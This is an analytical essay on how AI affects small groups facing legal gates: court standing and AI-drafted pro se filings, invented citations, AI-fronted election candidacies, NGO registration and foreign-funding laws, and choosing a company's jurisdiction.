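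The evidence so far favors the view that a human must always be accountable, since in most of these cases the law lets AI do the work only if a licensed person takes responsibility for it. Bulk approval weakens this evidence, because a person who signs 100,000 answers a year may barely review them. The view that AI should be allowed to provide these services under certain conditions would gain support if Utah let AI renew prescriptions without a physician's approval for several years, the renewals caused no more harm than ordinary ones, and injured patients were compensated. If reviewers regularly missed mistakes planted to test them, that would show that many human signatures already provide accountability in name only.

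## Whether courts are open to small groups using AI

If the three people in Ohio can't afford a physician, they could ask a federal court to strike down the rule that requires them to hire one. Their AI agents can draft the complaint in minutes, but the court will hear the case only if the right kind of plaintiff brings it.

### Who may bring a case

The plaintiff must be a legal person and have standing, the right to bring the case. In federal court, the plaintiff needs a real injury of its own that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. If Ohio's medical board has ordered the three to stop giving advice, they have an injury because they are losing customers, while a neighbor who merely thinks the rule is foolish has none. An organization can't create an injury by spending money to oppose something, as the Supreme Court held in 2024 when it rejected a challenge by doctors' groups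 to the rules on an abortion drug. State courts set their own standing rules, some of which are less strict.

Standing requirements limit the value of drafting complaints with AI. AI agents could write a thousand complaints overnight, but each would need a plaintiff with an injury.

A plaintiff must normally sue under its real name and pay a filing fee. The federal fee is $405, about twice the median fee in state courts, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). A judge can waive the federal fee for a person who is too poor to pay.

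A human may argue her own case in federal court, because a federal statute lets parties appear "personally or by counsel." A company can't, because whoever spoke for it would be representing someone else, which is a lawyer's job. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), a prisoners' association asked for a fee waiver, and the Supreme Court held, five to four, that only humans can get one. The Court relied on the rule about companies, noting that for most of two centuries corporations had been able to appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer.

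Forming the LLC therefore protects the three people's houses but makes it harder for them to use the courts. If the board fines the LLC, the company must pay a lawyer to contest the fine, even if the AI agents can write a good brief. Each of the three could sue without a lawyer over her own injury, but she couldn't represent the other two. In 1983, the federal appeals court in New York refused to let a company avoid the lawyer requirement by transferring its claim to its owner. Many small claims courts let an owner or employee represent a company, but they hear only disputes over limited sums.

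### A monkey and two machines

In 2015 the animal rights group PETA sued a photographer on behalf of Naruto, a macaque in Indonesia that had taken pictures of itself with his camera, claiming that the monkey owned the copyright. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the federal appeals court in San Francisco accepted that Naruto had standing under the Constitution, because it was bound by an earlier ruling about whales and dolphins. But it ruled against PETA because the Copyright Act doesn't let animals sue, and ordered PETA to pay the photographer's legal fees for the appeal. The full court declined to rehear the case.

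On that reasoning, Congress could let a nonhuman sue if it said so clearly. An AI system would still have to show that it had itself been injured, which would probably be harder for it than for an animal, since an animal can be hurt.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to get legal recognition for his AI systems in a different way. He sued in his own name, so no court had to decide whether software can be a plaintiff. He had applied for patents that named a system called DABUS as the inventor. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Britain's Supreme Court also ruled against him that year. He also tried to register the copyright in a picture, with another system listed as its author. The federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined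 to review that ruling in March 2026.

Thaler lost because he insisted on crediting the machine. The Washington court said that people can still register works they make with AI's help.

Litigants can use AI as a drafter in the same way. *GenAI revolutionizing court filings*, from the National Center for State Courts, describes asking a chatbot to write a petition for an Arkansas homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 for a bathroom he never remodeled. The petition was decent and needed only small changes. The homeowner is the injured party, signs the petition and pays if the court penalizes her for it. The chatbot isn't a party, so the rules about parties don't prevent her from using it.

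### More plaintiffs without lawyers

Two studies found a recent rise in the share of federal civil cases involving people without lawyers. Shah and Levy used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, leaving out prisoners' cases. Self-represented people were involved in about 11 percent of cases for nearly two decades and in 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used about 2.8 million filings and found a similar rise in the share of plaintiffs without lawyers, which reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of that year.

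These studies can't prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But the pattern of filings is consistent with that explanation. Shah and Levy found that nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs and was concentrated in cases such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. There was little growth in patent or product liability cases. Filings by people with lawyers did not fall.

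Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt was rising over the same years, and that people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. That would produce more self-represented defendants, but Shah and Levy found slightly fewer. Its argument about federal enforcement is better. Agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination cut back sharply in 2025, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. The paper also says Shah and Levy's data show a rise from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012, which would mean the years before AI were less stable than Shah and Levy suggest.

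Both studies also looked for AI text in the complaints themselves. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year since 2019, through a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. Georgetown Law describes these as complaints by people without lawyers, but the sample also includes lawyers' complaints and probably overrepresents them, since lawyers often upload documents to the archive it came from. The pre-2023 result is good evidence that the detector rarely mistakes legal prose for AI, but it doesn't show how much AI text the detector missed.

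In Santa Clara County, California, 72 percent of complaints by self-represented people showed signs of AI in 2026, up from 19 percent in 2024, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Law360 Pulse's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts* gives 34 percent for complaints by lawyers. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported in November 2026 that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints from the county, depending on its settings. The 72 percent estimate comes from tools that the Stanford researchers recalibrated with nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations. The figures leave out debt collection cases and come from one wealthy county with many technology workers, so other places may well be lower.

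### Winning is still rare

Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that looked AI-written with other complaints by self-represented people in the same period. He scored each complaint on its vocabulary and how much its sentences varied in length, and used complaints from before ChatGPT to set the threshold for flagging. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 for the others, but judges dismissed them more often, in 61.1 percent of finished cases compared with 53.6 percent. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4 percent and the others won 8.4 percent, or about 3 of 47 cases compared with 28 of 333, which is too few wins to show a difference.

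The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI hurt anyone's case. People with weak claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, perhaps because lawyers have already turned them down. Apparent first-time filers also brought 79 percent of the flagged complaints, compared with 70 percent of the rest, and many recent cases are still open.

Shah and Levy compared cases from before and after chatbots became available, counting only those that ended within 180 days. Dismissals rose from about 60 to 63 percent and settlements from about 20 to 23 percent, while outright losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the plaintiffs won in either period. This rate is lower than Cohen-Sasson's partly because the total includes settlements and dismissals. The results are mildly encouraging for people without lawyers. If AI had mostly brought in worthless claims, settlements should have become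 a smaller share of outcomes, but their share rose and their number more than doubled, from about 390 to over 900 a quarter.

Some of these plaintiffs had no other way to bring a case. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a software manager named Zhong who approached roughly 80 lawyers and legal organizations about suits alleging discrimination against Asian American applicants. He and his son then used AI to write the complaints, and have had some early success.

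The new plaintiffs don't seem to be mainly the poorest people. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent as filings surged.

### Invented citations and banned filers

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of cases in which courts have caught people using false material from AI, most often citations to nonexistent cases. He had counted more than 1,200 by April 2026, about 800 of them in American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The database can't provide an error rate, because it includes only mistakes that a judge noticed and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. The count could keep rising even if chatbots made fewer mistakes.

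Some judges require people to disclose their use of AI, but coverage is uneven. Denning, in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*, found only one trial court district in North Carolina with an order on the subject. Disclosure rules probably add little, since anyone who signs a federal filing already vouches for it, and people who don't check their citations may not read the local rules.

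Penalties for lawyers are heavier than they used to be. In March 2026, a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700, which OPB says may be a record. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a judge barred a California lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs over fictitious citations (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). People who represent themselves have no legal career to protect and may be unable to pay a fine. In January, a federal appeals court reminded them that they too must be accurate and honest (Thubron, *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*).

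Judges can also restrict what a person files. Thubron describes Donald Sauve, who sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge in Minnesota. A court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month. With help from ChatGPT and Claude, he then submitted a typed complaint and 50 additional filings, each of which a clerk had to read and enter in the record. The presiding judge dismissed that case too, and ordered that anything more from him be "shredded without any additional notice."

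Under a California statute, someone who has lost at least five cases in seven years while representing herself can be declared a "vexatious litigant," who needs a judge's permission before filing another case without a lawyer. These orders work because they apply to a named person. AI makes it easy for her to produce more complaints, but it can't give her a new name to file them under. Filing through a new LLC wouldn't help much, because the LLC would need a lawyer willing to sign.

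### What a cheap claim costs the other side

A person who expects to lose may still sue if answering the claim costs her opponent more than making it costs her. According to lawyers in Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*, large numbers of AI-written motions had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, in which employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49 percent in a year. Law firms that represent defendants have a reason to stress the problem, but Shah and Levy's figures also suggest a growing burden. The average self-represented case produced 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days in mid-2025, up from 16.9 before chatbots.

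The clearest example of this kind of pressure predates chatbots. DoorDash, a delivery company, had required its couriers to settle disputes in private arbitration, and by 2019 about 6,000 had filed claims at once. The couriers' side paid about $1.2 million in fees, while DoorDash faced a bill of nearly $12 million before any hearings began. A judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with most of them in 2020. Each claim came from a real courier and a law firm organized the campaign, so a small group with software could not have done this alone. Many companies have since changed their contracts so that such claims proceed in batches.

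Requests for government records have a much lower barrier. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, any person, including a company, may request records without giving a reason or showing an injury. The agency normally has 20 working days to answer, and most noncommercial requesters get two hours of searching and 100 pages free. AI agents could help a small group write precise requests and read thousands of pages of replies. But sending hundreds of requests at once may only lengthen the queue, and agencies can treat related requests as one if the requesters are working together.

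Objections can be powerful when delay is expensive. A developer who has borrowed $50 million at 8 percent pays about $333,000 a month in interest while an appeal over its permit holds up construction. The objector generally has to live or work close enough to be affected. The number of objections matters less. A federal agency went ahead with a 2017 plan to repeal internet rules after receiving 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of which New York's attorney general found to be fake. A single student had submitted 7.7 million comments opposing the repeal, and broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million supporting it.

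Larger opponents also have AI. Docket entries in cases where the parties had lawyers rose by 23 percent over the same period. Lawfare reports that Neal Katyal, a leading Supreme Court advocate, used AI to prepare for an argument and found that it had predicted one justice's question almost word for word. Georgetown Law is more concerned about debt collectors, who already file in bulk and often win because the defendant never responds. With AI, they could sue many more people, and poor defendants who don't respond would lose automatically. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel 2025) warns that as people gain access to justice, its delivery may suffer. The number of judges is limited, and any of these filers can take up their time.

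### Cheap filing and cheap winning

Suppose one of the three has her own $50,000 claim. The prices below are invented, but the 1 percent chance of winning alone is close to the rate in Shah and Levy's data.

| | With a lawyer | Alone, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of bringing the claim | $24,000 | $600 |
| Chance of winning a judgment | 40% | 1% |
| Average cost per judgment won | $60,000 | $60,000 |

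AI has made it 40 times cheaper for her to sue, but a win costs as much on average as it would with a lawyer. If her claim is good, this comparison understates the benefit of AI, because the 1 percent success rate includes many weak claims that lawyers would have rejected. If AI raised her chance of winning to 10 percent, a win would cost $6,000, and hiring a lawyer would be much harder to justify.

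A plaintiff with a 1 percent chance of winning might still sue, because her opponent would have to spend $15,000 to get the claim dismissed and might settle instead. If one opponent in five would pay $2,000 to settle, she can expect an average of $400 from settlements and $500 from judgments, or $900 in total from a suit that costs her $600. But she needs a separate injury for each suit, and in California five losses could be enough for a court to restrict her from filing more.

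Her expected gain also depends on who pays the legal bills. In the United States each side usually pays its own. If courts ordered her to pay the other side's $15,000 in just 5 percent of cases, that would cost her $750 on average and turn her $300 gain into a $450 loss. If the loser always paid, as is usual in England, she would owe nearly $12,000 on average. Such orders deter people with assets, such as a house, much more than people without them.

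Fee-shifting can help small plaintiffs too. Under federal civil rights laws, a losing defendant usually pays the plaintiff's lawyer, but a losing plaintiff pays the defendant's lawyer only if the suit was frivolous. The prospect of paying both sides' lawyers encourages defendants to settle. A plaintiff who represents herself with AI gives up that advantage, because she has no lawyer's fees for the defendant to pay.

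Most states, including Ohio since 2025, have anti-SLAPP laws, which protect people from suits meant to silence them. If a hospital chain sued the three for criticizing it, they could ask the court to dismiss the suit early, before the expensive exchange of evidence. The chain would have to show that it had a real case, and would owe their legal fees if it couldn't. The same law would protect a journalist if the three used AI to sue her for criticizing their health service. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether these state laws apply in federal court, which gives a wealthy plaintiff a reason to sue there if it can.

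The evidence from courts strongly supports the view that a human must always be accountable, since every case needs a plaintiff with an injury and someone who can be punished for what the filing says. It gives weaker support to the view that legal requirements burden the weak, because AI has let many more people file without visibly helping them win, while companies must still pay for a lawyer. This second view would be less convincing if a study of finished cases found that, among claims of similar merit, people using AI won nearly as often as people with lawyers. The first would be in doubt if courts began letting software appear for a company with no lawyer responsible for it.

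## Whether parties, NGOs and campaigns can organize without registering

If the courts uphold the rule on medical advice, the three people in Ohio can still try to change it through politics, and they don't have to register to argue against it. Ohio officials once fined a woman $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and in 1995 the Supreme Court held in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* that the First Amendment protects anonymous leaflets of this kind. But if the three want to raise money for a campaign or put their proposal on the ballot, they must give the state some names.

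### What registration gives and what it demands

A registered party can put candidates on the ballot under its own name, and a registered committee can lawfully collect money for a campaign. Registration can also bring tax benefits and the papers a bank requires to open an account. In return, the group must usually tell the state who is in charge and where its money comes from. A new party in Britain, for example, must name a leader, a nominating officer and a treasurer, and one person cannot hold all three posts.

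Some systems also require proof of support from real voters. Ohio lets citizens propose a law by petition, which must name a committee of three to five people to represent everyone who signs, so the three would be just enough. They would also need signatures from registered voters equal to 3 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or about 124,000 after the 2022 election. If the legislature then didn't pass their proposal, they would need the same number of signatures again to put it to the voters.

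If 70 percent of the signatures prove valid and each collector gets ten an hour, the first round would take about 17,700 hours and cost $443,000 at $25 an hour. AI agents could plan the routes and shifts, and if that raised the rate to 12 signatures an hour, it would save a sixth of the cost. But an agent can't sign as a voter, and Ohio requires a person to witness each signature.

### Ohio and Ethiopia

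Ohio is fairly permissive toward groups that want to change the law. Ethiopia was much more restrictive from 2009 to 2019, when the Charities and Societies Proclamation governed its nongovernmental organizations (NGOs).

| Step | Ohio | Ethiopia, 2009–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a group | A few people can start one without filing anything | The group had to register with a government agency, which could refuse |
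| Continuing | An unregistered group has nothing to renew | The group had to renew its license every three years |
| Taking foreign money | Lawful for research and general advocacy, but since 2024 not for ballot campaigns | A group with more than 10 percent foreign income couldn't work on human rights or democracy |
| Naming donors | A campaign committee must report them, while many other advocacy groups can keep them private | The group had to record every donor and refuse anonymous gifts |
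| Breaking the rules | Usually a fine, sometimes prosecution | The agency could remove the group's officers or close it, and officers risked prison |

The 10 percent limit was the most damaging rule for groups that had few donors at home. If an Ethiopian human rights group raised $5,000 locally and $95,000 abroad, it could continue that work only if it kept no more than about $556 of the foreign money. To keep all $100,000, it had to switch to other work, such as digging wells.

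### Who was legally on the ballot

Several people have tried to get an AI system elected. In the best-known attempts, either the legal candidate was a human or the campaign never reached the ballot.

Steve Endacott, a British businessman, stood for Parliament in Brighton in July 2024 as "AI Steve," an avatar that discussed policy with voters. M and McDill report in *No hallucination* that, in the Electoral Commission's view, Endacott himself would be the member of Parliament if he won. Candidates must be at least 18 and have British or Irish citizenship, according to Euronews' *Meet AI Steve the UK's avatar election candidate* (2024). UK Parliament's official result, *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*, lists "AI, Steve" last of eight candidates with 179 votes, or 0.3 percent. He lost his deposit, which candidates get back only if they win more than 5 percent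 of the vote.

Officials in Wyoming were less willing to accept a chatbot's name on the ballot. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne in 2024, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions while he signed papers and attended ceremonies as its "meat avatar." The city clerk certified the campaign. *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK* (Wolfson, 2024) describes her dispute with Wyoming's Secretary of State, Chuck Gray, who said VIC was ineligible because it wasn't a registered voter. The county then put Miller on the ballot under his own name because, according to its notice, *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (Laramie County, 2024), people didn't generally know him as VIC and he had always distinguished himself from the program. He won 327 of 11,036 votes, or 3 percent, according to StateScoop.

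Miller tried again in 2026, for the US Senate. Ballot Access News reports that he asked to appear on the Republican primary ballot only as "Victor." Gray's office told him to resubmit the application and clarify that he was a qualified voter and not a bot, but he never did, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026). Miller complained that no other Senate candidate had to confirm in writing that they were a person. A federal judge refused in May to order Gray to accept the application and dismissed the case in September, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate* (2026). The dismissal was without prejudice, so Miller may sue again.

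Gray objected to Miller's ballot name and to his refusal to say that he was a human voter. Neither objection would stop a candidate who fills in the form properly and then promises to do whatever an AI system recommends. Miller's nephew Landon ran for Cheyenne's city council in 2026 with the same aim. The city listed him under his own name, according to KOWB's *Artificial Intelligence Run For Wyoming U.S. Senate Seat Rejected*.

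A ban on such promises would be hard to enforce. Politicians already take instructions from party leaders and advice from pollsters, and a court would have to work out why a council member voted as he did. Voters can still remove him, and prosecutors can charge him if he takes a bribe. The company that supplies the AI may have more control over it than voters or prosecutors do. OpenAI shut down VIC in 2024, and Miller had to start building a replacement, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026).

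Colombia allowed a similar arrangement openly. Gaitana, an avatar, campaigned in March 2026 for seats in Congress reserved for Indigenous peoples. The electoral council had rejected the original plan as unconstitutional, according to El Español's *Gaitana, la candidata indígena a las elecciones legislativas de Colombia* (2026). It then approved a version in which a registered human would follow the results of online votes, with AI summarizing each bill for the voters. Votes for Gaitana counted for the engineer Carlos Redondo in the Senate race and the sociologist Alba Luz Rincón in the House race, according to El País' *Gaitana IA, la candidatura hecha con inteligencia artificial para ganar una curul* (2026). Gaitana received fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2 percent of those cast for the Indigenous seat (Acosta, *‘Gaitana IA’*, 2026). In La República's *Podemos llegar al mundo* (2026),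 Redondo said Gaitana had once led in voting intentions and blamed the defeat on negative campaigning.

Gaitana's founders planned to require approval from at least 100 people for each decision. One of them told Acosta that nobody can manipulate a hundred people "if you don't even know who they are." But if the platform doesn't verify voters' identities, one person with AI agents might be able to cast all hundred votes. To prevent this, the platform would need identity checks like those at a bank, which would have the same weaknesses.

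Denmark's Synthetic Party, which artists founded in 2022, never qualified for the ballot. It wanted humans to stand for election and carry out a program derived by AI, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. Vice's *This Danish Political Party Is Led by an AI* reports that it had 11 of the 20,000 signatures it needed. It wasn't among the 12 parties eligible for the March 2026 election. Statistics Denmark's *Folketingsvalg 2026* shows that one new party did qualify through signatures, so the requirement was demanding but could be met.

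An AI system can more easily get a title from people who already hold power. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for how it worked. The same month, a small Japanese party, Path to Rebirth, announced an AI leader and named a doctoral student as the party's nominal head.

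### When governments restrict foreign money

In *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016), Dupuy, Ron and Prakash found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted laws restricting foreign money for NGOs between 1993 and 2012. Countries that received more foreign aid were more likely to adopt such a law, especially after competitive elections. They argue that a government that has just won a close election sees foreign-funded NGOs as potential help for its opponents in the next one. The study can't rule out that donors send more money to countries where politics is already tense. But if governments were mainly worried about fraud or waste, it is hard to see why competitive elections would make them act.

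Ethiopia fits this pattern. Its ruling party faced an unexpectedly strong opposition in 2005, passed the NGO law in 2009 and, with its allies, won nearly every seat in parliament in 2010. *Who Survived?* (2015), by the same three researchers, reports that most of the country's local human rights groups disappeared, as did most "briefcase" NGOs, which existed mainly on paper to collect grants. Many surviving groups changed their names or moved to work that the law still allowed.

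The law's defenders have a point about the briefcase NGOs it removed, some of which may have been wasting donors' money. But the government could have removed them by checking whether they did any work, without stopping real human rights groups from using foreign grants. A 2019 law lifted that restriction, although regulators suspended several rights groups in late 2024.

Chaudhry (2022), in *The Assault on Civil Society*, uses data on all countries from 1990 to 2013 to examine why governments sometimes repress NGOs with legal restrictions and sometimes with violence. More than 130 states have repressed NGOs in some way over the past three decades. She argues that violence is useful against an immediate threat, such as a protest, but can damage a government's legitimacy and bring more people onto the streets. Governments are more likely to use legal restrictions against long-term threats,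 such as NGOs that may influence elections. If she is right, a government that stops beating activists and starts canceling their registrations hasn't necessarily become more tolerant.

India, which Chaudhry examines closely, shows how hard it can be to identify the motive. It has canceled more than 20,000 organizations' permission to receive foreign money, in many cases because they failed to file annual returns. Some were probably inactive, while others had criticized the government. AI agents could help a small NGO file its returns on time, which would remove an easy excuse for canceling its permission, but they couldn't help much if officials were determined to find another.

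### Russia and Georgia

Since 2012, Russia has required NGOs that receive foreign money and engage in "political activity" to register as "foreign agents," a term many Russians associate with spying. Few registered voluntarily, so in 2014 the Justice Ministry gained the power to add groups itself. Human Rights Watch counted 158 designated groups by June 2018 and more than 30 that had closed rather than accept the label. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, which documented Soviet and modern repression, for failing to label its publications properly.

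Russia has since extended the law to people who are under "foreign influence," even if they have received no money. The list of foreign agents passed 1,000 names in 2025. People on it have been barred from standing for public office since May 2024, so a ministry can remove an opponent from the ballot by adding them to the list. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that the law violated the rights of 73 NGOs, but Russia had already left the court's system and ignored the ruling.

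Georgia passed a milder version in May 2024, despite large protests. Groups that got more than 20 percent of their money from abroad had to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power." Fewer than 500 had applied by the September deadline. Georgia has roughly 30,000 registered NGOs, but many of them received no foreign money, so dividing the two figures doesn't give a compliance rate.

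In April 2025 the Georgian parliament added a law modeled on the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, with prison terms of up to five years. Parliament also required foreign donors to get government approval before making grants. That August, a court froze the bank accounts of seven prominent NGOs that prosecutors accused of supporting violent protesters. The NGOs denied it. A freeze can have the same effect as a closure, though it doesn't count as one. The United States also cut most of its foreign aid that year, so Georgian NGOs would have lost money even without the new laws.

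### The rule against terrorist financing

Some governments have justified their restrictions by citing FATF, whose standards cover nonprofits as well as banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, FATF told countries to review their rules on nonprofits, which it called "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. Because a bad rating from FATF can hurt a country, a government that wanted more control over NGOs could present a broad law as an international obligation.

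In December 2020, Turkey passed a law against financing weapons of mass destruction that also expanded inspections of NGOs and let the interior minister suspend staff whom prosecutors had charged with terrorism offenses. Turkey defines those offenses broadly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) still put the country on its list for closer monitoring in 2021, and urged it to supervise nonprofits according to their actual risk.

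In 2016 FATF dropped its claim that nonprofits in general are particularly vulnerable, and in November 2023 it revised the standard again. Countries must now identify at-risk nonprofits and apply "focused, proportionate and risk-based" measures to them, without unduly disrupting lawful work. The revision gives NGOs a better argument against a broad law, but it doesn't repeal laws governments passed under the old wording or remove banks' incentives to close charities' accounts.

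### What AI changes for an unregistered group

The three in Ohio could use AI agents to read every disciplinary decision the medical board has published, compare Ohio's rules with those of other states, and send each legislator a brief about her district. They could also organize thousands of volunteers without an office. None of this normally requires registration if nobody pays them to lobby and they stay out of election campaigns.

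AI can also help these groups persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with a model changed opinions more than a written message did, but the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign would have to find voters willing to talk to its software, whereas the participants had already agreed to take part in a study.

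Cheap AI persuasion could weaken rules that require groups to register once they spend a certain amount. Suppose a state sets the threshold at $5,000. At $20 an hour, a group could pay for 250 hours of canvassing before reaching it, enough for perhaps 2,500 conversations. If an AI conversation costs 10 cents, the same money buys 50,000. A legislature could count messages instead of dollars, but that would burden volunteers who send a lot of email.

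The group would still need to register to collect money for a ballot campaign, nominate candidates as a party or claim most tax benefits. It would also need actual supporters. MOE's *Grupos significativos de ciudadanos* (2025), a guide by an election-monitoring organization, explains that a citizens' group in Colombia must name three people, get its logo approved and collect signatures before it can put forward candidates.

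### Hidden money and chosen opponents

Supporters of registration say voters should know who is trying to influence them. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee that published political videos. Some of its commentators said they hadn't known where the money came from. A group that could run thousands of convincing AI accounts would make hidden influence cheaper and harder to spot.

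A registration rule didn't expose the RT scheme, however, because nobody involved registered. Prosecutors could bring a charge under the law only after investigators had found the money, and the two defendants were in Russia, out of reach. Registration makes the donors of honest groups public, but the groups that most worry the public have the strongest reasons to avoid it.

Disclosure can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In 1958, the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a Black civil rights organization whose members had lost their jobs or faced violence when their membership became known. In 2021, the Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors, partly because the state rarely used them to investigate fraud. But it has upheld disclosure of election spending, which voters have a stronger claim to know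 about.

In October 2026, Pakistan's election commission proposed rules that would require parties to label material made with AI, keep records of it and stop using bots to create fake support, according to Geo News' *ECP warns political parties against using AI, deepfakes to deceive voters* (2026). The draft would also ban "false, derogatory or defamatory" deepfakes of judges, soldiers and other officials. Banning false videos protects voters, but because the ban also covers derogatory ones, it could protect a general from an obviously satirical cartoon. The rules would be easier to enforce against a registered party with a known office than against an anonymous network abroad.

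A law's wording doesn't always show how a government will use it. Georgia's leaders say their 2025 law follows the American one, which since 1938 has required people who act under a foreign principal's direction to register. But independent courts in the United States can restrain a government that applies such a law only to its critics, and Georgian NGOs have much less confidence in their own courts. The consequences of honest disclosure are a better guide than the wording. An Ohio campaign committee that names its donors can continue its campaign. An Ethiopian group that declared 15 percent foreign income lost the right to promote human rights, and a Russian politician on the foreign-agent list can't stand for election.

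Political registration gives the strongest support so far to the view that the gates burden the weak, although the weak here are mostly groups the government dislikes, rich or poor. The AI candidates also support the view that a human must always be answerable, at least formally, since officials recognized only humans as candidates. The first judgment would change if a study of several countries found that governments enforced foreign-funding rules as strictly against their allies as against their critics. The second would be in doubt if an unregistered group used AI agents to get a law passed and nobody could find out who ran the campaign.

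## Whether moving to another jurisdiction is enough

If Ohio keeps its rule on medical advice, the three people could register their company in a state or country without such a rule. That would change which law governs the company's internal affairs, but the three people and their customers would still be in Ohio.

### What a company can choose

A group that registers its company elsewhere can choose the company's legal form, its internal rules and how much the public record reveals about its owners. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, for example, have legal forms meant for DAOs. The group can sometimes choose its regulator too, because some countries license gambling or cryptocurrency businesses that serve customers abroad. Most other rules depend on where the business operates.

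| Question | Whose law usually applies |
|---|---|
| Who may manage the company | The place of registration |
| How much tax it owes | The place of registration, the places where people run it and trade, and the owners' home countries |
| Who may give medical or legal advice | The customer's state |
| Whether an advertisement misled customers | The customer's state |
| What it owes its staff | The place where they work |
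| Whether police can take its data | The place where the server is, or the home of the firm that controls it |

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the place where a company is registered, whether that is another state or another country, but only to relations among the company, its members and its managers. Many courts also use that law to decide whether a creditor can pierce the veil, so the place of registration could matter a good deal to the customer with the $2 million judgment. But that law wouldn't decide whether the dosing advice was negligent or whether giving it without a license was a crime, because those questions concern people outside the company.

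States sometimes disagree even about whose law governs a corporation's internal affairs. A California statute applies some of the state's shareholder protections to out-of-state corporations that do most of their business in California and have mostly Californian shareholders. In 2005, Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a Delaware corporation, so the outcome can depend on which state's court hears the case first.

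European law gives companies a similar freedom. A Danish couple who planned to trade only in Denmark registered their company, Centros, in Britain because Denmark required 200,000 kroner of capital and Britain required almost none. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1999 that Denmark had to register the company's branch anyway, though Denmark could still act against fraud.

Moving money abroad doesn't necessarily protect the owners either. In the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission accused an American couple of running a fraudulent investment scheme. The couple told a federal court that they couldn't return the profits because a trust company in the Cook Islands controlled the money. The judge jailed them for contempt, and an appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 1999.

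### Estonia's e-residency

Since 2014 Estonia has issued digital identity cards to foreigners, who can use them to sign documents and form an Estonian company online. The program had more than 144,000 e-residents and 44,000 companies in September 2026, according to its website, e-Residency. It cost the state €10 million in 2025 and brought in nearly €125 million, according to e-Residency's *Estonian e-residents generated a record €125 million of state revenue in 2025* (2026). Silver Tambur, co-founder of the magazine Estonian World, notes in Biometric Update's *Estonia e-Residency generates €125M in 2025* (2026) that revenue reached a record partly because companies paid dividends early to avoid a tax rise. He adds that only about 2,000 of the e-residents' companies paid any tax in a recent year.

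The Estonian Ministry of Finance's *The Estonian national risk assessment report in the field of money laundering* (2025) describes the checks. An applicant explains why she wants the card, passes a background check and goes to an Estonian embassy or similar office, where staff verify her identity and take her fingerprints. An AI agent could fill in the form for her, but it couldn't supply the fingerprints. From 2027, Estonia plans to let applicants scan their face and fingerprints with a phone. This would save applicants a trip, but it would also let fraudsters apply without meeting an official.

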